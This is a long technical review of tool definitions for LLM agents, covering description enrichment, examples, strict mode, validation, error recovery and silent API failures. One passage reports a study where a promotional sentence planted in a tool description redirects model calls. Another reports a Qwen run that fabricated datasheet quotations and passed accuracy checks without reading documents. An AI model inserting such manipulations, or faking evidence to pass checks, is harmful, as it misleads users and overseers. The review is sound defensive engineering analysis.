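| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
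| Purpose and parameter explanations | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

In finance, GPT-4.1 did best when tool descriptions contained only the purpose and guidelines. The paper looks for an explanation in the description of the price tool. Its guidelines included practical instructions, such as setting the end date one day later than expected, while its limitations included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". The model that wrote the description had evidently detected a conflict in its source material and left it unresolved for the model using the tool. A person reviewing the draft would probably have deleted that sentence.

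The explanation is reasonable, but the scores of 67.5% and 57.5% represent 27 and 23 of 40 tasks, from one run each. A statistical test comparing the full description, the best shorter one and the version without examples found no significant difference in any of the five columns. Of the 192 tasks, 57 were solved with the full description and 61 with the best shorter description for each column, even though the shorter ones were chosen using the same tasks. Shorter descriptions did about as well as longer ones, but the parts worth keeping varied between columns with no clear pattern.

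Parameter explanations added little here, and in finance GPT-4.1's performance stayed at the copied baseline. This is probably because the explanations partly repeated the parameter names and types already in the schema. The result does not justify leaving parameters undescribed in the schema.

A sensible first repair is therefore to state the tool's purpose clearly and give concrete instructions for using it, adding anything else only if a test supports it. A team can try this without controlling the server. Hasan and colleagues wrote a small program that runs on the application's side and replaces the server's descriptions with the team's own before the model reads them.

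### Argument errors in business software

In their study of ACE, Agarwal and colleagues looked more closely at single calls. They used 42 operations from Salesloft, a sales platform, and 86 from Kubernetes, where many tools have similar names and some arguments are nested (objects inside other objects). A language model wrote 130 requests for the first set and 164 for the second, and people then corrected them. The researchers compared the original definitions with three enriched versions. The first had a better tool description, the second added parameter descriptions, and the third added sample arguments as well.

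Each cell below lists the four results in that order, starting with the original definition. The error columns show shares of parameters, counted only where the model chose the right tool.

| Tools and model | Right tool chosen (%) | Wrong type (%) | Missing (%) | Incorrect or invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft, Granite 8B | 96.1, 97.0, 96.1, 96.1 | 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0 | 6.1, 15.0, 4.8, 0.8 | 3.4, 8.7, 3.0, 1.5 |
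| Salesloft, Llama 70B | 100, 100, 97.7, 99.2 | 23.4, 23.5, 15.9, 16.9 | 6.6, 9.1, 5.9, 0.1 | 4.0, 5.6, 3.3, 0.6 |
| Salesloft, Llama 405B | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 21.7, 24.2, 20.7, 25.2 | 43.3, 36.3, 44.0, 41.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Kubernetes, Granite 8B | 71.8, 59.2, 65.3, 65.3 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 9.4, 12.3, 9.2, 12.2 | 5.3, 5.3, 1.7, 8.0 |
| Kubernetes, Llama 70B | 90.3, 93.2, 92.7, 91.2 | 11.4, 13.9, 7.3, 3.5 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 19.1, 18.9, 13.4, 12.0 |
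| Kubernetes, Llama 405B | 91.3, 89.5, 90.8, 92.0 | 12.3, 15.3, 14.9, 15.1 | 2.5, 3.0, 2.2, 1.3 | 11.3, 15.3, 12.2, 13.7 |

The full treatment helped most clearly on Salesloft, where the two smaller models almost stopped leaving arguments out. Llama 70B also improved on Kubernetes, where wrong types fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. But improving the tool description without adding anything about the parameters made both smaller models omit more arguments on Salesloft. Granite's share rose from 6.1% to 15.0%. Rewriting only the top-level description could therefore increase argument errors.

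Enrichment made Granite less accurate on Kubernetes. It chose the right tool for 71.8% of requests with the original definitions, but for only 59.2% with the new descriptions and 65.3% at both higher levels of enrichment. Sample arguments also raised its share of incorrect values from 5.3% to 8.0%. According to the paper, the additional text may confuse a small model when many tools are alike. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit most from enrichment, but its Kubernetes figures are evidence against this.

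Llama 405B, the largest model, gained almost nothing, and its type errors increased on both sets of tools. It tended to write every value as a string, including numbers and whole nested objects. Llama 70B sometimes wrapped a value in a copy of the schema's notation, so that `"All"` became an object with a type and a value. Better wording is unlikely to prevent either error, but an automatic check before the call could catch both.

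Agarwal and colleagues also ran 600 requests against 46 IT help desk tools that in-house developers had carefully documented. They compared the developers' definitions with a stripped version, in which each description only repeated the tool's name, and with a version written by ACE. ACE's version produced 27% more correct and successful calls than the stripped one and did about as well as the developers' own. Automatic enrichment can apparently repair a nearly empty definition, but these results don't show that it improves on a careful human one.

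Neither enrichment study tested current models. Leading models now make few type errors, so they probably have less to gain from fixes for those errors. They would still benefit from having missing facts added to the definition, because even a stronger model can't read the tool's code.

### Do examples help?

The two studies seem to disagree about examples. Hasan and colleagues conclude that a developer can remove them without a significant loss. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding them cut Granite's missing arguments on Salesloft from 4.8% to 0.8% and Llama 70B's from 5.9% to 0.1%. In Bandlamudi and colleagues' help-desk test, the share of cases without errors rose from 11% to 76%, which also favours examples.

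Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Agarwal and colleagues counted wrong parameters in a single call, while Hasan and colleagues counted completed tasks, most of which take several calls and can fail for reasons unrelated to arguments. A model in a long task can also recover from a bad argument if the tool returns a useful error. An example might therefore prevent many argument errors without much increasing the number of completed tasks.

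Hasan and colleagues' test was also too small to detect a modest benefit from the examples. Based on the percentages in their table, removing the examples changed the number of completed tasks from 23 to 22 in finance, 14 to 12 in locations, 6 to 7 in code repositories and 10 to 7 in web search, with no change in 3D design. The total fell from 57 to 52 out of 192 tasks. Either chance or a small real effect could easily produce that difference.

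Whether to add a description or an example also depends on the kind of argument. The price tool takes a few flat values, and one clause can explain a date format. A Kubernetes request can contain objects several levels deep, which are hard to describe in prose but easy to show in an example. Most tools in Microsoft's survey had no nested parameters, but one had parameters nested 20 levels deep. The survey also cites a test by the company Composio in which flattening the parameters improved tool calling by 47%, so a developer who controls the tool may do better to simplify its input than to add examples.

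Anthropic has also shifted toward recommending examples. *Choosing a model*, an older page of its documentation, told developers to "prioritize descriptions over examples". In November 2025 the company introduced a separate field for sample inputs, and its post *Advanced tool use* reports that examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal testing. The post gives no details of the test, so it is hard to say how far the figure would apply to other tools. One of the post's samples is a feature request with labels and a nested object for the person who reported it, and another has only a title. A model can learn from the contrast which optional fields belong together, something a schema expresses badly.

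The same post advises against adding examples for tools with one simple parameter or for standard formats such as email addresses. Anthropic's newer guidance, *Define tools*, still puts descriptions first but recommends considering examples for nested objects and format-sensitive parameters. Every example has to be valid under the schema. An invalid one makes the whole request fail with an error, according to *Anthropic tool input examples* in the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to different models. Schema validation would not have caught ACE's example with two incompatible settings, since both values had the right type.

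OpenAI warns developers that examples "may hurt performance for reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer, and Microsoft quotes this warning. None of these studies tests it directly. The safest course is to add examples where call records contain repeated errors of structure or format, then rerun the same cases with the model the application uses.

### The cost of longer definitions

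All this text takes up context. LiteLLM estimates that a simple example takes 20 to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a nested one takes 100 to 200. These are few tokens for a single tool, but the model receives the definitions of all loaded tools together. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), which analysed 399 pieces of developer feedback on MCP, includes complaints about prompts of roughly 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions. Some developers also reported that tools stopped working because their descriptions were too long.

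One remedy is to load fewer tools. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 at a time, as a rough guide. Where a system has hundreds of operations, a search program can compare the user's request with the tool descriptions and pass only the closest matches to the model. Better descriptions improve this search. For Kubernetes, Agarwal and colleagues found the right tool among the top three matches for 71% of requests with the original definitions, and for 82% with fuller descriptions of the tools and parameters. For the top ten matches, the figures were 91% and 93%. Adding sample arguments did not improve the search, and on Salesloft it slightly lowered the top-ten figure.

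However, with a shortlist of the ten closest Kubernetes tools, Granite still chose correctly only 66% of the time, about the same as with the full set. The number of tools apparently didn't cause the errors, and cutting the overlapping descriptions or making them more distinct might have helped more.

### A description can attract calls without improving the data

A tool's description can affect how often a model picks it. Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing files or looking up locations. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet their standard and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with 20% for an even split. The share was highest for vague requests, at 78%.

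The experiment doesn't show that better descriptions made retrieval more accurate. It recorded only which server the model selected, without scoring the arguments or the returned data, and any of the five servers would have been a correct choice because they were chosen to be equivalent. The 20% figure also assumes that a model would otherwise select each server equally often, but models select some tools more often than others even when the tools are identical.

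In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 258 simple requests, offering it two copies of the same tool with the same description. The model called the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. They ran every later test in both orders to cancel out this preference for the first position.

They then added a sentence to one copy, calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and telling the model to call it whenever possible. The sentence contained no information about the tool, but GPT-4.1 made correct calls to that copy in 78.3% of cases and to the plain one in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" produced a ratio of about four to one.

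The share of requests that GPT-4.1 handled correctly with at least one of the tools changed little, from 81.0% with two identical descriptions to 78.9% with the boast. The boast redirected calls without improving them. When one copy instead included a usage example, the model used that copy slightly more, and overall correctness was 80.4%. These were simple functions, for which Anthropic also expects examples to help little.

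Wang and colleagues' rewritten descriptions were more honest than promotional claims. In a separate test, they measured which qualities of a description made GPT-4o mini more likely to select a tool. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%, and accurate descriptions of behaviour and parameters raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%. Brevity made little difference. When only one tool is right for a request, a clearer statement of purpose should help the model find it, as the plain aliases did in Zheng and colleagues' trial. But a more appealing description can also lead the model to choose that tool over a similar one that would have returned better data.

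After rewriting one definition, a developer should also rerun requests meant for neighbouring tools, with all the tools loaded and in more than one order. The test should compare the returned data with the expected data, because the model can select the rewritten tool more often and still give wrong answers. If strangers wrote the server, the team can delete any praise of a tool and any instruction to prioritize it before passing the definitions to the model.

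## Checking arguments before a call runs

Better descriptions didn't stop Llama 405B from writing numbers as text, but software can stop such errors before the tool runs. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an argument that breaks the schema. Validation checks the finished call. If the check fails, an error message lets the model try to correct the call.

### Constrained decoding

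A model writes its request one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid request, and blocks the rest. If *x* is the text so far and *V* is the set of allowed tokens, each token *t* in *V* gets the new probability

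P′(*t* | *x*) = P(*t* | *x*) / Σ P(*u* | *x*), summed over every *u* in *V*,

and every other token gets zero.

The share-price tool's `period` argument has six permitted values, from "1mo" to "5y". Suppose the model starts the value with "two" with a probability of 60%, "2" with 30% and "1" with 10%. No permitted value begins with "two", so the software blocks it, which prevents the model from sending "two years". The probability of "2" then rises to 75% and that of "1" to 25%.

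A developer turns on strict mode by adding `"strict": true` to a tool definition. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this guarantees that the tool name is valid and that the arguments fit the schema. The documentation's example is a booking tool with an integer parameter, `passengers`. Without strict mode, Claude might send "two" or "2" as text. Strict mode ensures that Claude sends an integer, but it could still be the wrong one if Claude misreads the request, so the documentation slightly overstates the guarantee when it says the response will always contain the number 2. Anthropic also tells developers that they have "no need to validate and retry tool calls", which is true of types and missing fields but not of wrong values.

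OpenAI uses the same flag. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes the feature from the older JSON mode, which ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it fits the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a new GPT-4o model followed complex schemas 100% of the time with the feature on, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complex schemas better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the feature. It also measures only whether the output fits the schema.

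Both companies launched the feature with support for only part of JSON Schema, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* still lists limits. If a rule uses an unsupported keyword, the developer has to check that rule after the model has written the call. Willison noted at the time, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, that OpenAI's launch version also required developers to set `additionalProperties` to false on every object. Support can also depend on where the model runs. As of October 2026, Anthropic offers the feature for some Claude models on Amazon's older Bedrock integration but not on the newer one, so a team that switches to the newer one could lose the guarantee.

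Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested strict mode on its own. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 programming problems and a single tool, `run_tests`, for trying out its code. On 22 problems, the model instead called the function that the problem had asked it to write. Rewriting the tool definition didn't solve this, as the model made 22 wrong calls with a richer schema and 23 with a terse one. Having the model write out its thoughts first raised the number to 59. Strict mode cut the wrong calls from 22 to 0, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61. This result probably overstates the benefit of strict mode, because with only one tool, blocking invalid names leaves only the right one. In an application with 20 tools, the model could still choose any of the 19 wrong ones.

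Developers sometimes worry that constrained decoding makes a model's answers worse. Wang and Sang cite 2024 work by Tam and colleagues, who found that it can hurt reasoning. Wang and Sang's own result suggests the opposite, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task. Neither finding settles the question for current leading models. Constraining only the arguments may do less harm than constraining the whole answer, because the model can still reason freely before it writes the call. A team can test this by running the same tasks with strict mode on and off and comparing success rates.

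### The region-code example

A validator is still useful with strict mode on. It can enforce schema keywords that the provider doesn't support, and the team can add rules that no schema can express. For example, standard JSON Schema can't require `start_date` to come before `end_date`.

Xiong and colleagues give an example that shows how far a schema can go. A user asks about Australia, and the tool takes an abbreviation for the region. In one chain of calls the model sends "Australia", and the call fails. In another it sends "US", which has the right form but is the wrong country. Suppose the tool wants a two-letter country code and the developer writes the rule into the schema, with `region` as a required parameter:

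```json
"region": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}$",
  "description": "Two-letter country code, e.g. AU for Australia"
}
```

The `pattern` keyword holds a regular expression, a rule for the permitted text, which here allows exactly two capital letters. The symbols `^` and `$` tie the rule to the start and end of the value. Without them, JSON Schema would accept any text that contains two capitals in a row, including "AUSTRALIA". Developers can use the `format` keyword instead for dates and email addresses, but many validators ignore it unless the developer enables that check.

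The table shows which check would stop each argument for a question about Australia.

| Argument | Required and type | Pattern | List of real codes | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No region | Fails | | | |
| 36 (a number) | Fails | | | |
| "Australia" | Passes | Fails | | |
| "OZ" | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| "US" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "AU" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

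If the developer lists the real codes in the schema as an `enum`, the schema can catch every error here except "US". No rule about `region` alone could catch that error, because "US" is a valid code that would be correct for a different request.

### Checks that go beyond the schema

To catch "US", a program has to compare the argument with what the user asked. It can search the request for country names, convert each to its code and check that `region` is one of those codes. This works when the user names one country. If the user wants to compare Australia with the United States, both codes are legitimate, and if the user says "here", the program has no country name to check against. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the model or the user rather than replace the value automatically.

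Comparing the arguments with the request can also reveal a missing detail. In an example from *ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for the coordinates of Rue de l'Église in Paris. The model sent only the street name, and the tool returned a street of that name in Boësses, a different town. The call raised no error. A program that checked whether each place in the request appeared in the arguments would have detected that "Paris" was missing.

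For identifiers, the program can look up what the value refers to. If the model enters "APLE" for a question about Apple's shares, a check of the ticker's format will accept it. So will a check that the ticker exists, because APLE belongs to Apple Hospitality REIT, a company that owns hotels. The lookup helps only if it returns the company's full name and the program compares that name with the request. Even then, a search for the word "Apple" in the name would miss the error.

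Some mismatches between a user's words and a tool's permitted values are easy to repair. Van Dam (2025), in *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, tested models on 55 spoken-style requests, including some to an app for recording incidents in a data centre. When a user mentioned a "power cell", one model sent that phrase instead of the permitted value, "battery". Such errors occurred fairly often, and a program can detect them because the value isn't on the list of permitted values. Van Dam suggests correcting them with a table of synonyms or by picking the permitted value with the closest spelling.

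Matching on spelling is risky for data retrieval because "Austria" is only two letters short of "Australia", and the codes "AT" and "AU" differ by one letter. A synonym table that a person has checked is safer. Better still, the developer can have the model send the country's name and the wrapper convert it, so the model never has to supply the code.

### Returning an error the model can use

Polyakov and colleagues describe a unit converter that accepts "Pa" but not "Pascals". The tool's definition didn't state this, but its error message included the required format, and the model corrected the call. The error message for an invalid region code could likewise include the parameter name, the rule and an example of a valid value: "`region` must be a two-letter country code, such as AU for Australia."

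A retry can also make things worse. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted comedy films from 2000 to 2019. The model sent "2000-2019" as the year, and the tool returned an error saying that a year should have four digits. A repair step changed the value to "2000", and the tool returned films from that year. The paper presents this as a successful recovery, but the result covers only one of the 20 years, and there is no longer an error to show that something went wrong.

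The design of the repair step made this likely. Its prompt gives the model the schema, the old arguments and the error, but not the user's request, and it allows only one call. To repair the call correctly, the model would have had to make 20 calls or tell the user about the gap. A team that automates repairs should therefore include the request in the prompt and repeat the comparison with the request after each repair.

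### A schema check with automatic repair

The film example comes from RETO, a system that helps small models complete tasks with several tools. Before each call runs, a component called the Schema Gate checks that every required argument is present and that types and `enum` values are correct. It doesn't check patterns, so it would pass "Australia" on to the tool, which would have to reject it. If the gate or the tool rejects a call, the system first tries simple edits, such as deleting an unexpected argument. If that isn't enough, it asks the model for a corrected call, and the gate checks the new call too. The system makes at most five repairs per task and keeps them out of the main conversation, so failed attempts don't clutter the context.

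Zhe and colleagues tested RETO on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with stored and simulated tool results. GPT-4o judged whether each task succeeded. With RETO, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on an average of 49.5% of tasks across the six test sets, compared with 12.2% for the better of two standard methods. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 0% to 17.1%.

These gains come from RETO as a whole, which also predicts the order in which a task needs its tools and shows the model only the tools for the current step. In one example without RETO, Qwen made up the tools' replies and never completed a call, so some of the improvement probably came from getting the model to call tools at all. When the researchers removed the gate and the repair step together, success fell on all three test sets they tried. They never tested the gate without the repair step, so the study can't show how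 much the schema check contributes by itself.

### Training models to respond to errors

An error message helps only if the model acts on it. Polyakov and colleagues trained models to act on error messages using a method called ToolReflection. They ran a model on training tasks, collected the calls that failed, and paired each one with the tool's error message and the correct call. They then trained the model on these examples together with ordinary ones.

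They tested the result on 89 requests for five real tools, including a unit converter and a flight schedule, and allowed three attempts at each request. In a harder version, they removed the example of how to use the tool from the prompt. The percentages are the shares of requests that succeeded.

| Training data | With usage example: first try | With usage example: last try | Without example: first try | Without example: last try |
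|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 45.9% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Plus made-up tools | 72.9% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Plus made-up tools and corrections | 72.9% | 72.9% | 44.9% | 62.9% |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 56.2 points on the harder version, but 33.7 of those points came from adding 141 made-up tools to the training data. Training on corrections added the other 22.5, mostly on retries. Without that training, retries did not improve the score on the harder version.

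When the prompt included a usage example, correction training made no difference. The model without correction training scored 72.9% with an example, while the corrected model scored 62.9% without one. Adding an example is also much cheaper than training a model if the developer controls the tool definition. The training may be more useful for tools with poor documentation that the developer can't improve.

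ToolReflection was least effective at correcting wrong values and meaningless output. It fixed 57% of errors in how parameters were written, such as missing or invented names, but a wrong value often produces no useful feedback. Before the correction training, 9% of calls were valid in form but had the wrong tool or arguments and raised no error. On 100 longer tasks in which each call depended on the one before, success rose only from 13% to 17%.

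In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on longer recoveries. They inserted failures into ToolBench records and had GPT-5 write the steps to fix each one, producing more than 50,000 examples. PALADIN also uses a list of about 55 typical failures with advice for each. When a call fails, the system finds the most similar failure on the list and follows the advice. It rereads the documentation and corrects the arguments if the request was badly formed, and stops and reports the problem if the access key is invalid.

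The researchers tested the trained models with and without this list. For comparison, they also tested an agent based on an earlier method called CRITIC. A second model spotted errors, and the agent, which apparently had no recovery training, chose from ready-made recovery actions. The table shows the share of failures each system recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Ready-made actions (CRITIC) | Recovery training only | Training and list |
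|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

In all four models, ready-made actions without training did better than training without the list. This suggests that a team could get much of the benefit without training by writing the advice into its error messages. The comparison isn't exact, because the CRITIC agent had a second model to help it and its own rules for retries.

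PALADIN says little about faulty definitions. Many of the failures it covers are timeouts, overloaded servers and refused access, and it assumes that the documentation is accurate. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries that the models learned from, then simulated the tools and graded the results. A model trained on GPT-5's style of recovery might score better with GPT-5 as the judge than with real tools.

### When a check causes the error

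A check enforces whatever the schema contains, including its mistakes. Suppose the model sends the original price tool a `start` date, which its schema doesn't declare. What happens next depends on the check:

- By default, the validator accepts the extra argument, and the wrapper may discard it.
- If the developer has set `additionalProperties` to false, the validator rejects the call, and the model gets an error.
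- The Schema Gate deletes unknown arguments and lets the rest of the call run, so the tool returns the last month of prices.
- Constrained decoding stops the model from writing `start` at all. The model has to use `period`, and the log contains no sign that it needed anything else.

If a schema's list of country codes leaves out "AU", a validator will reject the correct code, and the error will show that the list is incomplete. Under constrained decoding, the model has to pick another country or leave the region out, so there is no rejection to reveal the gap. A team should therefore test a new schema with validation alone, fix the gaps that the rejected calls reveal, and only then turn on strict mode.

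A call constrained to the schema must include a value for every required parameter, even if the user didn't supply one. The model can ask the user for the missing value before making the call, but models often guess instead. Marking a parameter as required makes sense only if every valid call needs it.

A constraint can stop a model from retrieving data. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts figures from datasheets, the technical documents for electronic parts. The model was supposed to open the datasheet with tools, find a figure and return it in a fixed format, which the developers tried to guarantee by attaching a JSON schema to each request. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final answer. With Qwen, an open model on a different server, it applied from the first token and blocked the token that begins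 a tool call.

Qwen therefore never opened a datasheet. It still filled in the required fields, including made-up quotations from the document, and passed the accuracy check on every figure. The figures may have come from its training data or from the prompt, which a later review found had leaked the graded answers. Ye and Lin noticed the problem only because someone read the log of tool calls and found it empty.

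They fixed it by removing the schema from the request and giving the model a tool for submitting its answer. The format then applied to that tool's arguments, and Qwen started reading the datasheets again. They also wrote a program that flags a correct answer if the model made no call to read the document, or never used the search or table tools that could confirm the figure. It raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions. It also caught all 50 planted faults, but these were all the kinds of missing calls it checks for. It can't detect when a model reads the document and still returns the wrong figure.

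Calls can also be lost after the model has written them. With many open models, a program called a parser finds the call in the model's text and passes it to the application. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, with the set-up recommended for its model family. In 166 responses, the model wrote a recognisable call but the parser found none, because it was built for a different format. The server reported no errors. Changing both the prompt template and the parser recovered calls in 196 of the 200 responses and raised the score on the simplest group of tasks from 0% to 96%. Neither change recovered any calls on its own.

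In both cases the application's record contains no tool call, just as it would if the model had access to the tool but didn't call it. Before examining the tool's description, a developer should read the model's raw output and send a test request that can't be answered without the tool.

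## Reading what the tool returns

A tool call can pass every check before it runs and still lead to a wrong answer. The API may return less than the model asked for, the wrapper may drop part of the response, or the model may misread what it receives. Many MCP definitions don't describe the returned values, so the model often has to interpret them from field names and numbers alone.

### What can be wrong with a result

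A tool may return a number without its unit. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, uses two units, TPM and FPKM, but its API doesn't indicate which one a value is in. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports this fault and many others in scientific tools.

A tool may return a score without the formula needed to interpret it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, scores each site as −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* estimates the share of false positives. Singh and colleagues saw an agent read a score of 500 as a raw count, when it means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰. A score only 10 points higher would mean a *q* ten times smaller.

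A search tool may return only some of the matching records. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank has more than 61,000 entries, but one search tool for it returns at most 1,000 records. An agent that counts the returned records will report 1,000 matches for any search that has more.

The API may also ignore a filter. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research APIs plausible but wrong filter names, such as `organism=human` for a database that expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested for missing records returned fewer than requested without an error. In all,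 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs, calls an ignored filter a "silent drop". It also describes a "semantic downgrade", in which the caller weakens its request to fit what the documentation allows. The share-price assistant did this when it requested two years of prices because it had no way to request only March.

A small error in a definition can cause a silent drop. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models the documentation for nine real APIs and asked them to count records. With correct documentation, the models gave the right count 92.1% of the time. When the researchers changed one filter's name in the documentation, the models gave the right count 3.5% of the time and a wrong count 89.8% of the time.

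Some results are complete and well labelled but wrong. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes outdated values and values from a near-duplicate of the right item, both of which still fit the schema.

### An audit of 15 scientific tools

Singh and colleagues studied ToolUniverse, a platform that gives AI agents access to scientific databases and software. They examined 15 of these resources, which have 104 ToolUniverse wrappers between them, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 failures to the API, which typically lacked something that the resource's own website offers, and 25 to the wrapper. They couldn't attribute three to a cause, and the remaining 11 came from limitations of the databases themselves and mistakes by the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, while the agent misinterpreted a result only five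 times.

One failure involved ClinVar, a public archive of reports on human genetic variants and disease. ClinVar combines the reports on a variant into an overall classification, but some reports don't count towards it. The website marks the ones that count with a "C" and the others with an "N". The API returns the same information in the field `ContributesToAggregateClassification`. The ToolUniverse wrapper, `ClinVar_get_submitted_records`, drops that field from the API's response.

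An agent that calls this tool correctly gets a well-formed list of reports and no error. If a user asks how many reports the overall classification is based on, the agent can't exclude the ones that don't contribute to it, and a count of the whole list may be too high. The missing field has to be added to the wrapper, because a better prompt or a stronger model can't fix this.

The 198 cases tested places where something seemed likely to go wrong, so the 91 failures among them do not measure how often ordinary requests fail. A language model had listed those places after reading each tool's documentation, release notes and bug reports. The paper also describes the selection of the 15 resources in two ways, once as random and once as based on documented candidate failures.

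The split of failures between layers is also rough. Comparing an API with a website will mostly reveal gaps in the API, and each test named the database to use, so the agent had few decisions to get wrong. Some failures occurred because the API lacked a function, such as the gene sequence analysis on the website of KEGG, a database of biological pathways, which is a different problem from returning misleading data. At least one label looks mistaken, because the paper counts a field missing from a wrapper as a misinterpretation by the agent.

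Even so, the ClinVar case and others like it show why a developer should compare the raw API response with what the model received before blaming the model. A call record that contains only the wrapper's output can't show that the wrapper dropped a field.

Models cope badly when part of a result is missing. Zheng and colleagues found that damage to tool results lowered success more than any other kind of damage, for every model they tested. In one set of 144 cases, they removed evidence from the result. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 28% of them. A person reviewed 60 of the cases and judged that all or part of the answer was still recoverable in 41. This comparison favours the person, because only their count included partial answers.

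### Finding the right value in a long result

Even a complete result can be hard for a model to read. APIs often return JSON with tens of thousands of characters and several layers of nested objects. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, an IBM-led study, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models only on reading such responses. They collected real responses from six API operations, covering hotels, car rental, flight seats, shoes and company filings, and wrote 1,298 questions about them. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters across the operations.

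The questions came in three types. A lookup question asks for one value, such as the area of a hotel room. A filtering question asks for every entry that meets a condition, such as hotels with free parking. An aggregation question asks for a result that combines entries, such as their sum. The models either read the JSON and answered directly or wrote a short Python program to extract the answer.

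The choice of method changed performance by 3% to 50%, depending on the model. Code gave better overall results for 13 of the 15 models and was more accurate on filtering and aggregation for all 15. Direct reading was better on lookup questions for 10 of the 15. The best overall accuracy was about 77%.

The table compares GPT-4o's answers when it read the tool's response directly and when it used code. The prompt included a schema of the response in both cases.

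| Question type | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1% | 14% |
| Filtering | 26% | 8% |
| Aggregation | 40% | 2% |

A developer could therefore use code for counts, totals and filtered lists, and let the model read single values directly. As Kate and colleagues recommend, this code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage.

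The advantage of code is probably smaller for current models. The main comparison required an exact match, which penalised direct answers that were right but wordy. A second version accepted extra words and told the models to reason step by step. There, direct reading beat code on filtering for 8 of the 15 models and on aggregation for 10. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to. Code still keeps intermediate data out of the conversation, and its output is easier to pass to another tool.

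Every method did worse on longer responses. When Kate and colleagues lengthened a response from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Models also did better when the answer was near the end of the response. Typical errors were reading the area of the wrong hotel room and confusing fields with similar names, such as `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`.

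Cutting each response down to the parts needed for the answer made the text 12 times shorter on average and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points. The researchers used the known answer to decide what to keep, so this is an upper limit on the gain. A tool with a parameter for choosing which fields to return might achieve some of it, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Models that ignore or invent results

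*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use the data that tools return. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. A model that answers from memory therefore gets the answer wrong.

Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, calling the tool and using its result faithfully in 86.3% of these tasks. For nearly all the models, the most common failure was not calling the tool at all. Apart from two Llama 3.1 models, the models ignored the result after calling the tool in only 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30%. All 19 models rarely invented details that weren't in the result (0.1% to 2.4%).

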